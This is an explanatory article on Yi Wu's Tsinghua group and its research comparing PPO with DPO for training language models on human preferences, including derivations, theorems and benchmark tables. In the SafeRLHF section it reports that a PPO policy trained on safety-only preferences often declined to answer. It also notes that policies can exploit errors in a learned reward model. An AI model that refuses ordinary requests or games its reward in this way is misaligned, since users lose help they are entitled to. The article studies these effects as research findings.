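# Yi Wu's group at Tsinghua: PPO versus DPO, and systems for large-scale RLHF

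## Background: the group, and two ways to train a model on preferences

Yi Wu is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more of them. Since 2024 Wu's group has studied how to apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The group compared two methods for training a model on human preferences, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and found that PPO does better when its settings are right. Many researchers had by then come to favour DPO, which is newer and much simpler. The group has also built two software systems, ReaL and AReaL, that make reinforcement learning for language models run faster on large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs).

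### People and institutions

Wu earned his PhD at Berkeley, worked as a researcher at OpenAI from 2019 to 2020, and is an assistant professor at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS). Most of the group's work on these topics is in three papers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods and was presented as a talk at the machine learning conference ICML that year. *REAL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first of the group's two systems and was presented at the systems conference MLSys in 2025. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the second and was presented at NeurIPS 2025. Wu's talk *Effectively Scaling Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) presents the two systems as successive answers to one problem, which grew as the field moved from chatbots to models that reason at length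 and then to agents.

Wu, Wei Fu and Zhiyu Mei co-wrote all three papers, and Shusheng Xu and Jiaxuan Gao co-wrote the comparison and AReaL. Fu was Wu's doctoral student at IIIS while developing AReaL. Chao Yu, a co-author of the comparison who is now at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, had earlier led the group's work on PPO in games. Researchers in that area tended to avoid PPO because they thought it used data inefficiently. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2022), by Yu, Velu and colleagues, showed that it mostly matched or beat the favoured algorithms on four sets of games. The paper's advice included using large batches of data and small updates. The 2024 study of language models also used large batches, and it made the same general argument that a neglected algorithm does well when configured properly.

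Wu and several of his co-authors also belong to the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Wu leads Tsinghua University's *OpenPsi Lab*, which shares its name with a company, OpenPsi Inc. According to Innovators Under 35's *Yi Wu* (2025), an award profile, Wu's team founded the company in 2023 to sell reinforcement learning technology and built an assistant for editing spreadsheets. KrASIA's *What will define AI?*, an interview with Wu, calls the 2023 start-up Prosocial Intelligence and adds that it later evolved into AReaL. By then the group had a much larger partner in Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company behind Alipay. The AReaL Team, with members from IIIS and Ant, published its first release in February 2025, and Ant adopted the system to train its Ring reasoning models. The partnership was still active when a joint project of Ant and Tsinghua helped fund *AREAL-DTA* (2026), a follow-up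 paper on efficiency.

The researchers who compared PPO with DPO had years of practice with PPO and a company that sold reinforcement learning. That background is a reason to consider what other groups found, though it doesn't make these results wrong.

### From preferences to a reward

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt $x$, it gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. Training on a vast body of text produces a policy that continues a passage much as the people who wrote the training text might have, including those who wrote carelessly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the policy to make the responses that people prefer more likely.

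*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, describes the usual procedure in three phases. First, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate good example responses. The SFT model then writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The last phase uses the comparisons for reinforcement learning, which needs a numerical score to maximise, but the comparisons don't directly provide one.

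The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It treats every response as having a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend on the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, people pick each one 50% of the time. A gap of 1 means that people pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. The derivation of DPO depends on this.

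Developers then train a reward model $r_\phi$ to estimate the scores. It is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winner and loser), the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the data. If the reward model puts the preferred response 1 point ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it puts it 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31.

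It would be a mistake to maximise this reward and nothing else. The reward model has learned from a limited set of responses, and a policy that wanders far from them will find text that scores well for no good reason, or will collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. The objective therefore charges the policy for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model itself:

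$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ y \sim \pi}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The objective is the reward minus $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability of producing a response and the reference model's. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce a response, the penalty reduces the objective by $\beta \times 2.3$ for that response. The average log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, so this term is called the KL penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one allows it to move further away. PPO and DPO are two ways of optimizing this objective.

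### PPO: sample, score, update

The objective is hard to maximise directly because the policy has to pick discrete tokens, and gradients can't be computed through that choice. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and error. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for reinforcement learning in general, well before anyone applied it to chatbots. PPO alternates between collecting fresh data with the current policy and making several small updates on that data. For a language model, each token is an action $a_t$, and the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far.

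A round begins with the policy writing responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished response, and the KL penalty comes off the score. That leaves a problem of credit, since one number at the end says little about which of several hundred tokens deserved it. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is an estimate of how much better things went after token $t$ than the critic had predicted. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, by way of this objective, in the notation of Fu and colleagues:

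$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \min\Big(u_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\Big)\right], \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $u_t$ compares the token's probability under the current policy, with parameters $\theta$, to its probability under the policy that wrote the response. The clip function clips this ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, which removes the gain from making large changes based on one batch but doesn't prevent them. Take $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common value, and a token that had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. If the token has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.12; with a negative advantage, the gain from lowering it stops at 0.08. But if an update has lowered the probability of a token with a positive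 advantage to 0.05, the minimum in the formula is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

$\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are easy to confuse. The clip compares the policy with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is the policy itself at the start of the round and so changes as training proceeds. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which never changes in the standard method.

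All this takes four models, each commonly as large as a language model in its own right: the actor (the policy in training), the critic, the reward model and the reference model. Mei and colleagues break a round into six computations:

1. Actor generation: the actor writes the responses, token by token.
2. Reward inference: the reward model scores them.
3. Reference inference: the reference model computes how probable it would have found the same tokens, which the KL penalty requires.
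4. Critic inference: the critic predicts the reward to come at each token.
5. Actor training: the clipped objective updates the actor.
6. Critic training: the critic adjusts its predictions to what happened.

Inference here means a single pass over existing text, whereas generation needs a new pass for every token and training needs a backward pass and a parameter update. These steps place very different loads on the same hardware, and ReaL was developed in response to that mismatch. A small academic laboratory also has to fit four models in memory, and a badly trained critic or a poor batch size can spoil the result without any error message.

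### DPO: the same objective without the loop

Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford found a way to train a model on preferences without using a reward model or a critic, and without generating responses during training. Their derivation has three steps.

The first is to solve the RLHF objective on paper. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

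The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divided by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum because, for a given prompt, the objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The formula is of little direct use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

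The second step turns the formula around to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So a policy carries a reward function within it, namely the one for which it would be optimal.

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the gap between two rewards counts there, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the intractable term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the reward-model loss from before, with log-ratios in place of scores:

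$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

As an example with unrealistically large probabilities, suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.20 and the rejected one 0.30, and set $\beta = 1$. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After some updates, the policy gives the preferred response 0.30 and the rejected one 0.15. The ratios are then 1.5 and 0.5, the difference of their logarithms is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and $\sigma(1.10)$ is 0.75, so the loss falls to 0.29. If three in four people prefer the first response, training on their votes should settle at exactly this difference in log-ratios.

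With $\beta = 0.1$, which is closer to the values people use, the same shift in probabilities moves $\sigma$ only from 0.50 to 0.53. To reach 0.75, the first ratio would have to be $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times the second. A factor that large is plausible because the probability of a long response is a product of hundreds of small numbers, but it shows how far DPO may move a policy when $\beta$ is small. The loss in the earlier example would also have been 0.29 if the two probabilities had fallen to 0.10 and 0.05, even though both responses would have become rarer and other text would have taken their place. The group's theoretical objection to DPO starts from this possibility.

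Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy's implied reward still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate and produce bad text. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and its training loop resembles ordinary supervised learning. In experiments by Rafailov's team with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling sentiment and did as well or better at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

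Ideally, the responses in DPO's preference pairs come from the reference model itself. In practice, people want to reuse public datasets whose responses came from some other model. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues advised in the original DPO paper first training the reference model on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch.

### The puzzle of early 2024

In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimum, and DPO needs far less compute. By early 2024, DPO and similar methods often had the best results on academic benchmarks. Yet ChatGPT and Claude, the best-known products, reportedly used a separate reward model and algorithms such as PPO. Xu and colleagues opened their paper with this contrast.

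Neither ChatGPT's use of PPO nor the benchmark results are strong evidence of which method is better. ChatGPT came out in 2022, before DPO existed, so its makers can't have chosen PPO over DPO, and companies with large engineering teams can get a method working when others can't. A low benchmark score for PPO may only mean that nobody had tuned it well. In the slides for their ICML talk, Xu and colleagues asked whether a simplification like DPO can always perform strongly, and how to make PPO work. To answer the first question, they looked for a case, however small, in which a policy minimizes DPO's loss and is still wrong.

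## Why DPO can favour responses outside its data

Xu and colleagues found such a case with only three possible responses, and used it to prove half of a general result, Theorem 4.1, which compares two sets of policies. $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ contains every policy that can result from fitting a reward model to a preference dataset and then maximising the RLHF objective with it. $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$ contains every policy that minimises the DPO loss on the same dataset. Both sets can be large, because a limited number of comparisons doesn't fully determine the reward model or the DPO policy. According to the theorem, $\Pi_{\text{PPO}}$ is a proper subset of $\Pi_{\text{DPO}}$, so DPO can produce every policy that PPO can, and some that PPO can't. The theorem assumes that each method reaches the exact optimum of its objective.

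### The theorem and its counterexample

The first half of the proof shows that every PPO solution is also a DPO solution. A policy's DPO loss is the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so it can't go below the lowest loss that a reward model can achieve. Ideal PPO reaches this minimum when it is given a reward model with the lowest possible loss. It produces the optimal policy for that reward model, and this policy's implicit reward differs from the model's score only by a constant that cancels in the loss. Therefore, if PPO can exploit an error in a learned reward model, DPO can arrive at the same bad policy without training a reward model.

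For the second half, Xu and colleagues needed a DPO solution that PPO can't reach. Their dataset has one comparison, in which $y_1$ was preferred to $y_2$. The dataset doesn't include a third response, $y_3$, and the reference model never produces it.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

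Let $a$ and $b$ be the trained policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reference probabilities are equal and cancel, so the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive. It doesn't depend on the probability of $y_3$, so a policy that produces $y_3$ 90% of the time and $y_1$ the other 10% also minimises it. PPO can't reach that policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

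### What depends on the zero

Real language models don't have such zeros. They compute token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token, so the reference model gives every response a positive probability. If the reward model can also represent any set of reward scores, the two sets of policies are identical.

To see this, take any policy $\pi_D$ that minimises the DPO loss, and let $r_D = \beta \log(\pi_D/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This reward has the lowest possible reward-model loss, so reward-model training could have produced it. The optimal policy for it is

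$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\,r_D/\beta} = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\frac{\pi_D}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \pi_D$$

where $Z$ is 1 because the probabilities in $\pi_D$ already add up to 1. So $\pi_D$ is a PPO solution as well, and the two sets coincide.

Suppose instead that the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, that $\beta = 1$, and that three in four people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. DPO's loss is then lowest when $y_1$ is three times as likely as $y_2$, whatever the probability of $y_3$. The policies (0.71, 0.24, 0.05) and (0.075, 0.025, 0.9) therefore have the same loss. Likewise, a reward model fits the data best when it scores $y_1$ 1.10 points above $y_2$, whatever its score for $y_3$. If it scores $y_3$ the same as $y_2$, PPO's optimum is the first policy. If it scores $y_3$ 5.09 points above $y_2$, the optimum is the second.

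Xu and colleagues traced the problem in both methods to the narrow coverage of preference data, but they also pointed out a practical difference, which is what remains of the theorem. PPO applies the KL penalty to responses the model writes during training, even for prompts that have no comparisons, while DPO's loss has no such term. In the example, the policy that favours $y_3$ has a KL divergence of 1.77 from the reference model, so it loses $1.77\beta$ in PPO's objective unless the reward model scores $y_3$ highly enough to make up for it.

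This is only a partial safeguard. The group used $\beta = 0.1$ for both methods, and at that value PPO's optimal policy would produce $y_3$ about 90% of the time if the reward model scored it just 0.37 points above $y_1$. The KL penalty also can't explain much of PPO's lead in the group's dialogue test, where PPO scored 0.705 without the penalty and 0.718 with it, while DPO scored 0.611.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the counterexample that holds even when the reference model gives no response zero probability. They assumed that each response has its own adjustable parameter and appears in only one comparison. DPO's loss then approaches its minimum for any policy that drives every rejected response towards zero probability and keeps some probability on every preferred one. Nearly all the remaining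 probability can go to responses outside the data. Changing $\beta$ affects how fast training approaches the minimum but not where it ends up. A reward model with a separate adjustable score for every response would leave the same freedom, but Fisch and colleagues argue that explicit reward models are easier to regularise. They trained a policy to match the differences between the scores such a model gives to responses, and it did about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.

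Something similar happens in real networks, which share parameters between responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes how, when a small model, Pythia-410M, was trained with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, the preferred and rejected responses could both become less likely even as the gap between them grew. Probability could instead concentrate on other outputs that already had high probability. Those outputs aren't necessarily bad, but DPO doesn't evaluate them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss provides no direct signal to raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the comparisons.

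### A toy test and a safety dataset

Xu and colleagues first looked for the effect in a synthetic problem with 8 prompts and 8 responses. The policy and reward model were small neural networks, each prompt had one correct response, and the preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 under the reference model to 0.23, so the effect doesn't require the reference model to give a response zero probability. The reward model also gave high scores to some unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the correct policy. The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but not how often or how badly it would affect a language model.

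The group's evidence on language models comes from SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons. Its labels record which of two responses is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. Xu and colleagues combined these labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a different public dataset. They scored the results with two models that were released with SafeRLHF but not used in training. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the model the dataset's makers released, and lower harm scores are better.

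| Method (Llama 2 7B) | Starting model and data | Helpfulness | Harm | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Alpaca | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| DPO | Alpaca model | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| DPO | After more SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| DPO | Same, minus pairs with two unsafe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| DPO | Same, minus pairs with two safe responses as well | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
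| Iterative DPO | Round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO | Round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO | Round 3 | −3.26 | −10.21 | 99.9% |
| Iterative DPO | Round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO | Alpaca model | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO | After more SFT on safe responses | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| PPO | Minus pairs with two unsafe responses | 5.88 | −9.12 | 92.6% |
| PPO | Minus pairs with two safe responses as well | −8.04 | −4.51 | 94.9% |

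Xu and colleagues blamed DPO's poor first result on distribution shift, since the Alpaca model's responses differ from those in SafeRLHF. SFT on safe responses from SafeRLHF reduced the mismatch, and DPO's safety rate rose by 16.4 points. They concluded that the shift affects DPO more than PPO. This holds for the safety rate, but PPO's was already 99.5% and could barely improve. The extra SFT raised helpfulness by 2.57 points for DPO and 2.78 for PPO.

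Filtering out pairs of two unsafe responses made DPO both safer and more helpful. Also filtering out pairs of two safe responses raised its safety rate to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell by 5.32 points because those pairs contained most of the information about helpfulness. The second filter hurt PPO even more. Its reward model could now learn only about safety, and since refusing is always safe, the policy often declined to answer. With both filters, DPO beat PPO on all three measures, an exception to the paper's claim that PPO did better in every experiment. The comparison isn't quite fair to PPO, because its filtered runs seem to have started from the Alpaca model, while DPO's had the extra SFT.

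Iterative DPO is a more direct test of distribution shift. The model generated new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and each round used the latest policy as the reference model. After four rounds, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO (99.9% against 99.5%) but still less helpful (−2.96 against +1.69). The test doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses, because iterative DPO also adds a reward model.

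On the older Llama 1 7B, SFT gave a safety rate of 46.5% and DPO raised it to 93.1%. Iterative DPO was the safest, at 100.0% with a harm score of −11.86, compared with 98.6% and −10.22 for PPO. PPO was again more helpful, with a helpfulness score of +0.66 compared with −2.79 for iterative DPO. Which is better depends on how much helpfulness one would give up for 1.4 more points of safety.

### When the models can't represent everything

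The argument that PPO and DPO have the same solutions assumed that the reward model and the policy can represent anything. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result. Ideal RLHF and ideal DPO give the same result, whatever the size or coverage of the dataset, if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and the network can represent the best DPO policy. Any real gap must come from a failure of these assumptions or from imperfect training.

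A poor reference model doesn't by itself break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence fails when the reference model favours a rejected response so strongly that the RLHF optimum still favours it. But DPO's derivation only requires the gap in rewards to match the change in log-ratios, whichever response the optimum favours. If the reference model is 20 times as likely to write the rejected response, and the reward justifies a threefold correction, both methods should still favour the rejected response by about 7 to 1. That is a reason to improve the reference model or lower $\beta$, and it applies to PPO as much as to DPO.

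Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when one or both models are too limited, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| Reward model | Policy | Which does better |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Equal |
| Adequate | Too limited | RLHF, or equal |
| Too limited | Adequate | DPO, or equal |
| Too limited | Too limited | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either |

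Drawing fresh pairs from the current policy doesn't reliably fix DPO if only the policy is too limited, but it can make DPO perform better than RLHF if the policy and the reward model are too limited in the same way. Shi and colleagues tested the table's predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers and the reward model by freezing most of its layers, and the better method changed as predicted.

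They also cite the group's SafeRLHF results as a case of RLHF winning with a perfect reward signal, but PPO used a learned reward model on SafeRLHF. The group's coding experiments fit better because tests check the programs.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) explains how a policy's limited capacity causes errors in DPO. A policy network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so its implicit reward usually can't equal the true one. DPO instead finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. RLHF with an accurate reward model optimises the policy's trade-off between reward and KL penalty instead.

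Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and produces the responses in proportion to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so all three are equally likely at the starting value, $\theta = 0$. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ DPO matches this by raising $\theta$ to about 1. This also makes B, the best response, less likely. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with the correct rewards would lower $\theta$, making B more likely, and so would DPO if most of the comparisons were between A and B.

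The data in this example includes all three responses, and the reference model covers them evenly. DPO can therefore fail even with good coverage, so unseen responses can't fully explain its failures. But the example's model has only one parameter, which is an extreme restriction, so we can't infer from it how badly a model with billions of parameters is affected.

Gopalan and colleagues also proposed a fix, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. The offsets account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. After AuxDPO training on a general preference dataset, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 27.1% after ordinary DPO and 25.4% before either. The results support the diagnosis of DPO, but the experiments didn't include PPO, so they don't show that PPO would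 have done better.

### Why a reward model may be easier to learn

Even when the models are adequate, RLHF may have an advantage over DPO in learning from limited data. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas a policy writes them token by token, so its probability for the first token has to reflect everything that might follow. This depends on the reference model as well as the reward, so even a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

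Shi and colleagues proved this for a task with two-token responses, in which only $k$ of $d$ features of the first token affect its reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity can have an error of order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, these errors are $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constant factors. The method that achieves the smaller error requires a lot of computation. An alternative that requires less has a weaker guarantee, which doesn't beat DPO's lower bound at the sample sizes where that bound applies. The proof also doesn't directly extend to longer responses. But in a test on 1,000 to 9,000 SafeRLHF comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

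Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations on a summarisation task. They used the DPO loss throughout, so the choice of optimiser couldn't affect the outcome. They trained one set of models directly on the preference data and the other on new pairs. To make these pairs, a reward model trained on the same preference data scored 25 new responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair. Training on the new pairs gave clearly better summaries without extra human feedback, and also improved models that had already been through DPO. Both sets of models had the same kind of regularisation, so a difference in the KL penalty can't be the full explanation.

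Distribution shift is harder to rule out. When the original preference data came only from the SFT model, a round of training on fresh pairs, starting from that model, did no better than ordinary DPO, which is consistent with mismatched data being the problem. A round starting from the DPO-trained model still helped, but DPO had already moved that model away from the data it was trained on, so this result also fits distribution shift.

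Swamy and colleagues favour another explanation, that judging a summary is easier than writing one. The reward model learns the easier task, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for fairly simple rewards. If so, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, fresh pairs improved the win rate by only about 1 point. Fresh pairs gave no improvement when the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge can't measure without already knowing what to write. Two-word summaries leave less room for unseen responses, so the first result fits distribution shift too. The word-overlap result is harder to explain that way, because DPO had again moved the model away from its original data and fresh pairs still didn't help.

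## What made PPO work, and whether its advantage held up

In the group's coding experiments, PPO with baseline settings made a 34-billion-parameter model much worse at programming than it had been after SFT. Xu and colleagues found that PPO improved the model instead when they normalised the advantages, used larger batches, and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy.

### The three settings

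Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a program earns 10 points if it passes its tests and 0 otherwise, as in the group's experiments, and 10% of programs pass. If the critic wrongly predicts 5 points for every program, the advantages are +5 for programs that pass and −5 for those that fail. Most of the training signal then makes the policy less likely to repeat what it wrote, without showing it what to write instead. Normalisation changes the advantages to +3 and −0.33. Any other constant prediction would give the same two numbers, so this kind of error in the critic does no harm. Normalisation also keeps updates a similar size when the scale of the rewards changes.

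A larger batch gives a more reliable estimate of which changes to the policy would raise the reward. The noise in this estimate falls with the square root of the batch size, so going from 64 responses to 512, the group's default, reduces it by a factor of about 2.8. Larger batches also help on hard problems. If only 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 contains no passing program 53% of the time, and the policy gets no example of what works. With a batch of 512, this happens 0.6% of the time.

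The third change concerns the KL penalty. Instead of keeping the reference model fixed, the group updated it as an exponential moving average of the policy:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

With $\alpha$ slightly below 1, the reference model trails behind the policy. Xu and colleagues reasoned that a fixed reference would hold the policy too close to the SFT model on tasks where it has a lot to learn. But with a moving reference, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves, not how far it can eventually go. This weakens the safeguard against strange responses that the group had credited to PPO in its theory. The penalty still helped on APPS, a set of programming problems, where a 13-billion-parameter model solved 15.1% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 13.0% with no penalty.

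### Adding them one at a time

Xu and colleagues tested the changes cumulatively, using Code Llama 34B for programming and Llama 2 7B for dialogue. The APPS columns give the percentage of problems for which at least one of the model's five programs worked. For CodeContests, a harder set, the model had 1,000 attempts per problem. The dialogue score comes from a reward model that the OpenAssistant project made and the group didn't use in training.

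| Method | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests | HH-RLHF dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% | 0.532 |
| Baseline PPO (batch of 64) | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% | 0.716 |
| + large batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% | 0.718 |

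Xu and colleagues wrote that large batches brought the greatest benefit, but advantage normalisation brought a larger gain in every coding column here. On introductory problems, normalisation added 20.1 points and the larger batch added 4.2. These gains depend on the order in which the group made the changes, though, and a large batch might have brought much of the improvement by itself if it had come first.

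Baseline PPO beat SFT on CodeContests by 4.3% to 0.9% when each model had 10 attempts, but lost when each had 1,000. This suggests that PPO training had made the model's programs less varied.

The three settings made little difference in dialogue, raising the score from 0.706 to 0.718. Baseline PPO was already well ahead of DPO (0.611) and iterative DPO (0.678), so careful tuning explains PPO's success on code but not its lead in dialogue. The group had built this baseline on DeepSpeed-Chat, an existing RLHF system, and it already included several standard PPO techniques.

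### Results in dialogue and programming

HH-RLHF contains about 170,000 comparisons of chatbot responses. The group used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' responses to 100 test prompts. It showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the verdict changed. PPO beat DPO 42 to 30, with 28 ties, and beat iterative DPO 36 to 28, with 36 ties. These margins are weak evidence, because if PPO and DPO were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about one time in five. Human judges also favoured PPO over DPO, by 45 to 29 with 26 ties, although they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time.

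On APPS, the programs' test results provided the reward for PPO and the labels for iterative DPO. The group tried three sizes of Code Llama:

| Model | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| 7B | Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 13B | SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| 13B | Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
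| 13B | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| 34B | SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 34B | Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| 34B | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every model size, but at 7B it did slightly worse than SFT, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that PPO surpassed every other method in all cases. PPO's advantage over SFT grew with model size. This may be because a stronger model writes more programs that pass, which gives PPO more successes to learn from.

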